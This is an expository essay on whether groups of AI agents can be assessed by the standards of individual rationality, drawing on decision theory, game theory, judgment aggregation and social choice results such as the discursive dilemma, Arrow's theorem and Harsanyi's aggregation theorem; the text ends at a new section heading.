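# Can the rationality of groups of AI systems be studied in the same way as the rationality of individuals?

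## What is being asked, and what individual rationality means

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs and choices. Economists, decision theorists and game theorists have defined it precisely for a single agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. AI researchers adopted the idea early, and many have described their aim as building rational agents. But AI agents (AI systems, nowadays usually language models, that take actions towards a goal) often work in groups. They write software together, trade with one another and join teams of people. In their survey of rationality in AI, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi list it as an open question whether the rationality of such groups can be studied in the same way as the rationality of individuals. They doubt that the answer is a simple yes. Even research on several interacting agents has mostly looked at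 the rationality of each one, and groups have dynamics, communication and shared goals that a lone agent lacks. They expect researchers to need a different approach that distinguishes between types of agent, and between groups of machines and groups that include people.

Game theorists already model communication as a move a player can make, and shared goals as payoffs that rise and fall together. So these features alone do not show that the method used for individuals fails for groups. The dispute is over whether this treatment leaves something out, and to judge that, we need to know exactly what the individual standard requires.

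### Belief, action and preference

Philosophers distinguish the rationality of beliefs from the rationality of actions. A belief is rational if it fits the evidence and does not contradict the agent's other beliefs. An action is rational if it serves the agent's goals, given what the agent believes. Suppose an AI agent reads on an airline's website that a flight leaves at nine, and books a taxi for six. If the website is wrong and the trip fails, the agent's belief and action were still rational. Another agent, which assumes for no good reason that the flight leaves at noon and books a taxi for nine, has acted rationally on an irrational belief. The two kinds of rationality still depend on each other. Chater (2025) observes in *Foundations of Rationality* that anyone who attributes a belief to a person, an animal or a machine already expects it to act reasonably given that belief. The same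 would hold for anyone who attributes a belief to a group.

Economists call an individual agent rational if its beliefs and preferences are consistent and it picks the action with the highest expected utility for itself. This definition deliberately leaves open which goals are worth having, so an agent that consistently prefers losing money to winning it can be rational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two basic conditions for consistent preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.

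The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Take an AI purchasing agent that holds supply contract A. It finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. It will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back. After agreeing to a hundred rounds of these trades, it holds the contract it started with and is a hundred dollars poorer.

Both conditions are disputed. It is far from obvious that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many decision theorists require only that an incomplete ranking could be completed without contradiction. Critics of transitivity describe a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and who may end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that the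 value of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes the option, the description should include the change.

### Expected utility

A ranking shows only the order of the options. To choose under risk, an agent also needs to know how much better one option is than another, which can be measured using lotteries. In a holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its chance, which is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has a utility of 0.75. The agent should therefore choose Bangkok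 over a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, but choose the lottery if that chance is 80 per cent.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when this arithmetic is legitimate. They added two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if one option ranks between two others, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as it. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse their ranking. An agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions.

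Independence is the condition people are best known for breaking. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn at random. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the remaining 66 pay $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. In each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the preference. The economist Maurice Allais published an example of this kind in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such preferences are irrational or the axiom is mistaken. Sane individuals therefore break these conditions too, so a group that breaks one is not evidence that groups are special.

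The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Scoring Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and still describes the same preferences. Two agents may give identical answers about every lottery even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. The theory therefore gives no basis for adding one agent's utility to another's.

### Inferring preferences from choices

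Preferences can't be observed directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from what people buy. This method, known as revealed preference, became a standard tool of economics. An observer records what an agent picks from various sets of options and looks for a utility function under which every pick was the best available. Choices can also reveal beliefs. If an agent would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, it presumably thinks heads more likely. Leonard Savage extended this idea in 1954 with a theory in which an agent whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if it had one definite probability for every event and one utility scale for outcomes.

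Some economists go further and say that a preference is just a pattern of choice. Completeness then follows automatically, since an agent that has to choose always chooses something. Most philosophers object that a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, and that the choice may not express it. The objection has some force for language models, whose choices can shift with the wording of a question. But the models are convenient subjects for the method, because a researcher can put thousands of choices to the same one. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering satisfy the four conditions more often than models that do not.

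Revealed preference needs only a record of choices, so in principle it applies to a committee, a company or a swarm of AI agents as readily as to a shopper. This is the best reason to hope that methods for studying individuals will carry over to groups. However, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when several agents amount to one, points out that anything counts as choosing its best response if its utility function is constant, since no outcome is then worse than any other. Savage excluded this trivial case with an axiom requiring that the agent prefer one option to another in at least one case. The precaution matters more for groups, because with a person we have independent grounds for thinking that there are goals to find. A utility function fitted to a group's past choices is informative only if it is simple enough that the group's next choice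 could contradict it.

### The best choice with limited computation

Working out the best action takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility at every instant, is therefore impossible in any nontrivial environment. A chess program that searches every line of play would eventually find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long. Having the agent first calculate how much calculating to do doesn't remove the difficulty, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

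Their remedy is to judge programs rather than single actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such an agent will sometimes make a move that a slower calculation would have shown to be bad, but this is not a defect if every program that avoids the error does worse elsewhere. The idea fits language models well, since a model that answers after a few seconds of reasoning should not have to match an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. One assesses the model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action given what the model has observed.

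When applied to a group, the definition doesn't specify whose computation sets the limit. Ten agents can divide up and finish a document too long for any one of them to read, but they then spend part of their effort telling one another what they found. The group's limit therefore depends on who can communicate with whom, and is not simply ten times one member's limit.

### Choices that depend on other agents

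Game theory covers choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Suppose two AI agents, working for different firms, use the same data service. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the service (defect), and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The table gives their payoffs, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
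|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. The second agent is in the same position, so two individually rational agents both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work, not what the other wants or whether the other is rational.

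Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An agent that alone switched to cooperation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 if it alone defected.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both agents prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are, including the two lopsided ones, where one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0, because any change would leave the agent with 5 worse off. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weaker requirement than having the highest total payoff. Mutual cooperation has a total of 6, compared with 5 for a lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection. This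 ranking depends on the payoffs chosen. If a lone defector received 7, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the lopsided outcomes would have the highest total.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, and Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against treating the Nash equilibrium as the natural solution. John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, because players can reward and punish each other, so cooperation in the long series does not show that defecting in a single round is irrational.

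In theory, cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know how many rounds they will play. Cooperating in the last round can't earn any future reward, so both players defect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian call it a troubling fact that players with unlimited reasoning power have no other equilibrium. They also report a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Roughly, following the agreed pattern of play can use up the memory a player would need to count the rounds and defect near the end. The pair earns more even though its members are worse reasoners, which is evidence against inferring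 a group's rationality from the rationality of its members.

### Three standards for a group

Collective rationality is how well a group does by some stated standard, and leaving the standard out causes a good deal of confusion. For example, the claim that the two defecting agents are individually rational and collectively irrational is true by one of the three standards in use and meaningless by the others.

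Group consistency means that the group's judgments or preferences do not contradict one another. A panel of AI agents is inconsistent if it votes that a contract is valid, that every valid contract binds the seller, and that this contract does not bind the seller. Group efficiency is how close the group's total payoff comes to the best possible total. The two defectors above earn 2 out of a possible 6. Group accuracy is how often the group's answer is true. A panel that labels 90 of 100 medical images correctly has an accuracy of 90 per cent.

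A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. A panel's opinions may be coherent but false, and two firms' pricing agents may each forecast demand correctly and still ruin each other. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because it requires adding up payoffs and, as the holiday example showed, utilities have no common unit. Researchers who study AI agents usually avoid this problem by awarding points or money and stipulating that these are what each agent wants. That stipulation is less plausible when the group includes people.

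Efficiency and accuracy also need a point of comparison. The *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, uses a demanding one, which is that the group must beat its best member working alone. This can be written as g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces on task x in isolation and g is what the group produces under an interaction structure I, the way agents exchange information. The term I matters most, because agents that never read each other's outputs are in effect separate agents, however able each is, unless something outside them, such as a vote count, combines their answers. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) also starts from the premise that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable group, and looks for the failure in how agents' private observations become the reasons on which the group acts.

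### Copies, mixtures and people

A group's abilities may also depend on its mix of members. A homogeneous group consists of copies of one model, a mixed-model group contains different AI models, and a human-AI group includes both people and AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and specialisation, and holds that the diversity that comes with specialisation brings gains that homogeneous groups cannot have. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but it is less clear whether giving them different instructions makes them different enough to count as specialists. Human-AI groups raise another problem, since the AI agents may read and write far faster than the people who are supposed to take part.

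Copies of one model have no close counterpart among the people for whom economists built the theory. They have the same training and dispositions, so they tend to act alike in a given situation and often make the same mistakes. If three agents each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they share every error, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. Real copies should fall somewhere between, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and each copy may have seen different information.

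Identical players also complicate the prisoner's dilemma. The argument for defection compares a player's options while holding the other player's choice fixed. But two exact copies that receive the same input and use no randomness will choose alike, so they can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. A defender of the standard theory will answer that neither copy's choice causes the other's, and that defection still yields more against any given choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* leaves the question open. It mainly uses the standard assumption that each agent gives its best response to the others, but allows that other notions of rationality may suit agents that meet copies of themselves or can inspect each other's parameters. This matters because some groups count as a single agent under another notion of rationality but not under best response.

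Chater raises a more radical possibility, that rationality is primarily social. Mathematics, science, law and markets are the most impressive rational systems people have, and no individual mind produced any of them. Logic and probability theory may themselves be products of long public argument. This suggestion is about people and their history, and it does not settle how to assess five language models sharing a task, but it does remove the presumption that the individual case must come first.

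There are three competing answers to this question. The first is that a group organised in the right way is itself an agent (a group agent), with its own beliefs, goals and choices, so the standard for individual rationality applies to it directly. The second is that only the members are agents, and a group is just individuals playing a game, which game theory already describes. The third is that groups need their own concepts, such as team reasoning, in which each member asks "what should we do?" and does its part in the best combination of actions.

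## The view that a group can be judged as a single agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have made the fullest case for judging a group as one agent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they argue that companies, churches and states can be agents distinct from their members.

### What makes a group an agent

The case depends on a definition of agency that doesn't mention brains. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions: an agent has states representing how things are (its beliefs), states representing how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. A company that wants more customers and believes a rival is about to raise its prices may hold its own prices down. The company's belief may be in a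 board paper and its goal in a strategy document, but they lead to action just as the tea drinker's do.

The reasons for being consistent then apply to groups too. A company that acts on both the judgment that a plant is safe and the judgment that it isn't will undo its own work. A company whose preferences are circular can lose money just as the purchasing agent did with its three supply contracts. In both cases the harm comes from acting on the attitudes, whether a brain or a committee produced them.

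List argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as physicists have a provisional reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Our best social science, he says, does treat groups as agents. Economists explain firms by modelling each as a single profit-maximiser, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List uses this to answer the objection that "the company believes" is only shorthand for what its managers believe. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

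This argument covers only some groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, since treating them as one doesn't explain anything better. On List's view, workers on strike are not an agent either, even though they act together and share an aim. A group can still be an agent if its members disagree. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) counts only groups that avow purposes as agents, and argues that such a group has to impose the discipline of reason on itself as a whole, not just on each member. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of the members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

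By these criteria, a thousand shopping agents that each buy for a different customer are a mere collection, even if their combined purchases empty a shop. A team of coding agents is a better candidate for being a single agent if it keeps a shared plan, revises it when a test fails, and has a coordinator whose commitments the other agents honour.

List also sees a close parallel between group agents and AI systems. Both are non-human agents that can affect the social world, and List suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. Each combines inputs from different sources (even a single language model's choices can look like a committee's), and each has to meet certain rationality conditions as a whole to function well. The parallel is weaker in one respect. A company's attitudes depend entirely on those of the people who make it up,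 but an AI system's attitudes don't depend in the same way on those of the people who build it. A group of AI agents is like a company in this respect, because the agents make up the group. We can therefore apply the theorems about how members' attitudes determine a group's attitudes to groups of AI agents.

### How consistent members produce an inconsistent group

Those theorems are the main obstacle to the single-agent view. To have beliefs, a group needs an aggregation rule, which turns its members' judgments into one judgment for the group. The obvious rule is a majority vote on each question. Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* how this rule goes wrong, using an example of three experts who make judgments about the year 2050. Let p be the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed a certain level, and q the claim that the Arctic Ocean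 will be free of ice.

| | High concentrations (p) | Link (if p, then q) | Ice-free ocean (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| **Expert 2** | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| **Expert 3** | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| **Panel, by majority** | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each expert is consistent. Expert 2 expects high concentrations but denies that they would melt the ice, and expert 3 believes they would melt it but does not expect them. Yet the panel concludes that concentrations will be high, that high concentrations mean an ice-free ocean, and that the ocean will not be ice-free. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed a version of it in multi-judge courts. One majority may find that there was a contract and a different majority that the defendant broke it, while most judges hold that the defendant is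 not liable.

The contradiction can also build up over time. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes bear on this decision, but the September majority may consist of different people and may not like what those votes imply. Any group that keeps a record of its decisions and means to act on them faces this problem, including a team of AI agents working on one project for weeks.

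The same problem arises with numerical estimates. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker (x), its number of workers (y) and its GDP (z), and all accept that z = x × y.

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| **Expert 2** | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
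| **Expert 3** | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| **Median** | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| **Average** | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

In every expert's row, output per worker times the number of workers equals total output. But the panel's median output per worker times its median number of workers is 2,756 billion, while its median total output is 2,900 billion. Using averages instead, the product is 3,090 billion and the total is 3,016 billion. Under either rule, the panel's combined estimates violate an equation that none of its members disputes.

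### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a short proof of when majority voting is consistent. Suppose every contradiction the group could reach is between two judgments. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if the group accepted two contradictory judgments, that member would accept both too. This can't happen, because every member is consistent. Three majorities, however, need not have a member in common. In the climate panel, experts 1 and 2 accept p, experts 1 and 3 accept the link, and experts 2 and 3 reject q, so nobody belongs to all three majorities. With an odd number of voters, majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent only if every possible contradiction can be reduced to a conflict between two judgments.

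List and Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority rule with a similar rule does not solve the problem. For questions linked like those above, no rule can meet all of their conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, always return a complete and consistent set for the group, give all members equal weight, and treat every proposition in the same way, based only on the members' views on that proposition.

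The climate panel shows why. If all members count equally and all propositions are treated alike, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. The claims p, "if p, then q" and "not q" have two supporters each, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them commits the panel to "not p", q and the denial of "if p, then q". In the logician's sense of "if", that denial means that p is true and q is false, which contradicts the other two commitments.

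Dietrich and List extend the result to numbers and other many-valued judgments, and weaken some of the requirements. They place six conditions on an aggregation rule:

- **Universality:** the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the judgments of two members makes no difference.
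- **Pairwise neutrality:** if the group splits into two camps with rival sets of answers, which camp wins does not depend on which set it holds.
- **Issuewise independence:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if a member switches to the group's view, the group's view stays the same.

No rule meets all six conditions if the questions include three or more answers that cannot all hold together, though any smaller selection of them can. The median rule fails only collective rationality, while averaging also fails reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but if one member then switches from 10 to the group's answer of 15, the average rises above 15.

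Dietrich and List show that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs and that nobody can manipulate must satisfy both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Giving up independence therefore has a drawback, although it looks like the easiest condition to drop. It seems odd for a panel to ignore its members' views on output and employment when it estimates GDP. Manipulation here means reporting a false judgment to pull the group's answer towards one's true judgment. Averaging makes this possible. For example, Expert 1 thinks output per worker is €116,000 while the average is €103,000, and could raise the average to exactly €116,000 by reporting €155,000. The median would stay the same for any report above €106,000. The median rule can't be manipulated but can produce contradictions, and for linked questions no rule that meets the first four conditions avoids both problems.

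How much this matters for AI agents depends on who runs them. One developer may be able to train all the members of a team to report honestly, but when rival firms supply the agents, each firm has a reason to train its agents to slant their reports.

Dietrich and List also ask how accurate a group's judgments are under these rules. In 1907 Francis Galton published the results of a contest in which about 800 fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than one per cent. Dietrich and List prove a general result of this kind by extending Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers yes-or-no votes. If members judge independently, have the same distribution of errors, and are each less than 50% likely to guess too low and less than 50% likely to guess too high, the median becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its probability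 of being correct approaches certainty. Contradictions between the group's judgments also become less and less likely, because true judgments are consistent with each other.

They consider these assumptions very unrealistic, since people share evidence and can be misled together. If members only tend to be competent, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy generally levels off below certainty. Copies of one language model are an especially clear case of shared influence because they have the same training. A designer can't count on making a group of copies consistent just by adding more.

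### Preferences that run in a circle

The same trouble arises when a group ranks options. Suppose three AI agents have to decide what to do with a piece of software.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Ship | Test | Redesign |
| **Agent 2** | Test | Redesign | Ship |
| **Agent 3** | Redesign | Ship | Test |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer shipping to testing, agents 1 and 2 prefer testing to redesigning, and agents 2 and 3 prefer redesigning to shipping. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each agent's own preferences are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Grandi points out that these cycles have the same structure as the discursive dilemma, because transitivity links three judgments at a time.

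In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Such a rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever rankings the members have. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that under any rule that meets these conditions, one member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

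The proof uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if the group adopts any preference they all share, whatever the others think. The whole group is decisive because it respects unanimity. Any decisive set with two or more members can be split into two camps. Suppose the first camp has agent 1's ranking, the second has agent 2's, and everyone outside the set has agent 3's. Both camps prefer testing to redesigning, so the group does too. If the group also ranks shipping at least as high as testing, then by transitivity it prefers shipping to redesigning, which only the first camp does. If it instead ranks testing above shipping, it adopts a preference that only the second camp holds. Either way, the group follows one camp against everyone else on one pair of options. A further argument from transitivity and unanimity shows that a set with this power over one pair has it over every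 pair, so that camp is itself decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive set with one member.

List and Pettit (2004) compared this theorem with their own in a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and found that the two are related but that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

### Ways round, and what they cost

Many groups are consistent, so they must give up one of the conditions. A common method is to vote on the premises and deduce the rest. The climate panel would accept p and the link by majority vote, then infer q, even though two of its three experts reject q.

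This method can even produce a decision that every member of the group opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority of two to one accepts each premise, so the group approves the sacrifice.

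The result also depends on which questions count as premises. If the GDP panel starts from output and employment, it reports 26 million workers. If it starts from output and GDP, it divides €2,900 billion by €106,000 and reports about 27.4 million. Economists may have a reason to treat GDP as the derived figure, but Dietrich and List warn that a complex system such as the climate may offer no such reason. Members can also still manipulate the conclusion. If the premises are output and employment, Expert 1, who believes that GDP is €2,900 billion, could report 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, which would raise the panel's GDP figure from €2,756 billion to about €2,900 billion.

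Another method is to choose the closest consistent set of judgments, meaning the one that contradicts the fewest of the members' individual answers. For the climate panel, each expert's own set contradicts four answers from the other two, and the only other consistent set contradicts five, so an arbitrary rule has to break a three-way tie. The method is also hard to compute. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) prove that finding the closest set is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may take a very long time to find. A computer can easily handle three linked questions, but perhaps not hundreds. Deducing conclusions from premises takes little time by comparison.

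A group can also let one member, a dictator, decide. If that member is consistent, so is the group, but the group ignores everything the others know. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) calls this solution degenerate. Teams of AI agents often have a coordinator, but one that reads the others' work and changes its mind is not a dictator in the theorem's sense. It combines their judgments informally, and the group is only as consistent as the coordinator is.

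Requiring unanimity also avoids contradictions, but it leaves questions undecided. The climate panel isn't unanimous on any of its three, so it would have no view at all. The last option is to keep majority voting and hope that members disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent if, roughly, the members can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all at one end. The member in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the group adopts that member's consistent views. But there is no guarantee that members can be lined up this way, and the climate panel's members can't be.

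Groups can still be consistent, but a consistent group must sometimes hold a view that most or all of its members reject, make no judgment, or base its judgments on the views of only some members. List and Pettit take this as support for their position. They reason that a group needs "a mind of its own" if its judgments can't simply mirror those of its members.

### Combining goals

An agent needs goals as well as judgments. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which leave out how strongly each member prefers one option to another, and with utilities a group can do better. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that the group's do too, and that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

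U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The proof starts from the premise that if all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes the members' and the group's expected utilities in the same proportions, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, possibly plus a constant.

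The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Suppose one agent gives plan X a utility of 1 and plan Y a utility of 0, and another gives X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 0.6. With equal weights, the group chooses X, by 1 to 0.6. If the second agent has twice the weight, the group chooses Y, by 1.2 to 1. Because utilities have no common unit, the agents' preferences don't determine which weighting is right. A developer who rewards its agents with points can choose the weights, but when the agents are people, someone has to justify the choice.

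People also disagree about whether a group should satisfy the independence condition. Suppose two agents with equal weight each need the same machine for an hour. Giving it to either has the same total utility, so independence requires the group to be indifferent between giving it to the first agent and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. One can answer, as Broome did about transitivity, that a fair allocation and an unfair one are different outcomes, and that a full description would include the fairness. But an individual choosing for itself does not have to consider fairness between members, which is a reason to doubt that the individual standard applies unchanged to groups.

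### When members hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's members disagree about what they want but agree about the odds. If they disagree about both, his result breaks down.

Suppose two agents share a computing budget, and each values every extra hour equally. Agent A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that demand will surge tomorrow, and agent B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They consider a bet in which B gives A ten hours if demand surges and A gives B ten hours if it doesn't. Arranging the bet uses up one hour from each of them. A expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7 hours. B expects to gain the same, so both want the bet. But a group that maximises the sum of their utilities will reject it, whatever probability it gives to a surge, because the pair loses two hours either way. Weighting the two utilities differently doesn't help as long as both weights are positive, because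 the stakes can be adjusted to recreate the conflict.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that if a group combines its members' beliefs in one step and their utilities in another, it can always respect unanimous preferences only by taking its beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 using Savage's theory. When members' beliefs and utilities are diverse enough, a group with one set of probabilities and one utility function can respect unanimity only by copying one member's preferences entirely.

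One response is that the unanimity in the betting example is spurious. A and B want the same thing only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should have to respect unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted average of the members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities, but it will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

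Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite course in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Critch kept the requirement that no other policy be better for one member, by that member's own beliefs, without being worse for another, and showed that an AI system serving two such members cannot keep their weights fixed. It has to multiply each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the system then observes. If A and B start with equal weights and demand surges, A's utility then counts nine times as much as B's (0.9 to 0.1). If demand surges again the next day, and both had given the same odds as before, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. Each member can accept this rule in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster.

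Such a policy is not individually rational in the usual sense. A rational individual changes its beliefs when it sees new evidence but keeps the same utility function. The shared system appears to change what it values because of a fact about demand. An observer who tested it as a single agent would find a fault. This is a stronger objection to the single-agent view than the discursive dilemma, because the group fails the individual standard by doing exactly what its members want.

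The objection is weaker for groups of similar agents. Copies of one model usually disagree about probabilities because they have seen different data, and they may be able to resolve the disagreement by sharing that data. If they do, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. Agents from different developers, or agents acting for people with settled and opposing views, are less likely to reach agreement.

### Are groups only synchronised individuals?

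A different objection is that there is no group agent to judge. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that a group is a number of individuals who have aligned their intentions. Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that early humans survived by learning to hunt with a common goal and a role for each hunter. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys also coordinate their movements, but each wants the catch for itself. On this account, human groups begin with individuals who agree at least on being a group, and everything else about the group results from combining their intentions.

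Spiegel concludes that List and Pettit's arguments show only that it is convenient to talk about group agents. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a description of every particle, but they reduce to the mechanics of particles, and in principle we could describe a company through its employees in the same way. The impossibility theorems don't show that groups have minds either. When a rule fails to give a consistent result, the natural conclusion is that the members have failed to form a group view, or should relax one of the conditions. Spiegel adds that even punishing a company means punishing people. When a US regulator fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, for example, employees who knew nothing about the violations may have borne the cost.

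The comparison with thermodynamics can also be used to defend group agents, since physicists reduced temperature to the motion of particles without concluding that temperature isn't real. List claims only a provisional justification for believing in group agents, and agrees that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. The theorems show only that if a group is to be consistent on linked questions, its view on each question can't be a simple count of its members' views on that question. Spiegel is therefore right that they do not prove that group agents exist. To predict whether the three workers will buy the guard, one has to know their decision procedure as well as whether each of them wants it.

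An individualist can accept both that and the consistency test. Spiegel says that a band would be irrational to try to hunt hares and antelopes at the same time if it can't do both, which is a judgment about the band's joint plan. So we can ask whether a group's decisions contradict one another without first settling whether the group exists as an entity in addition to its members.

Groups of AI agents complicate both positions. Spiegel's account requires members who want to belong, but an agent that labels images for a coordinator may not know the group exists. List's argument requires groups whose behaviour we can't explain without treating them as agents, but developers can often log every message the agents exchange. For a group of five agents, that log may be enough to explain everything the group did. Nobody could read the whole log for several thousand agents, though, and describing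 the group as one agent with a goal may be the only practical way to predict what it will do next.

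## The view that a group is individuals playing a game

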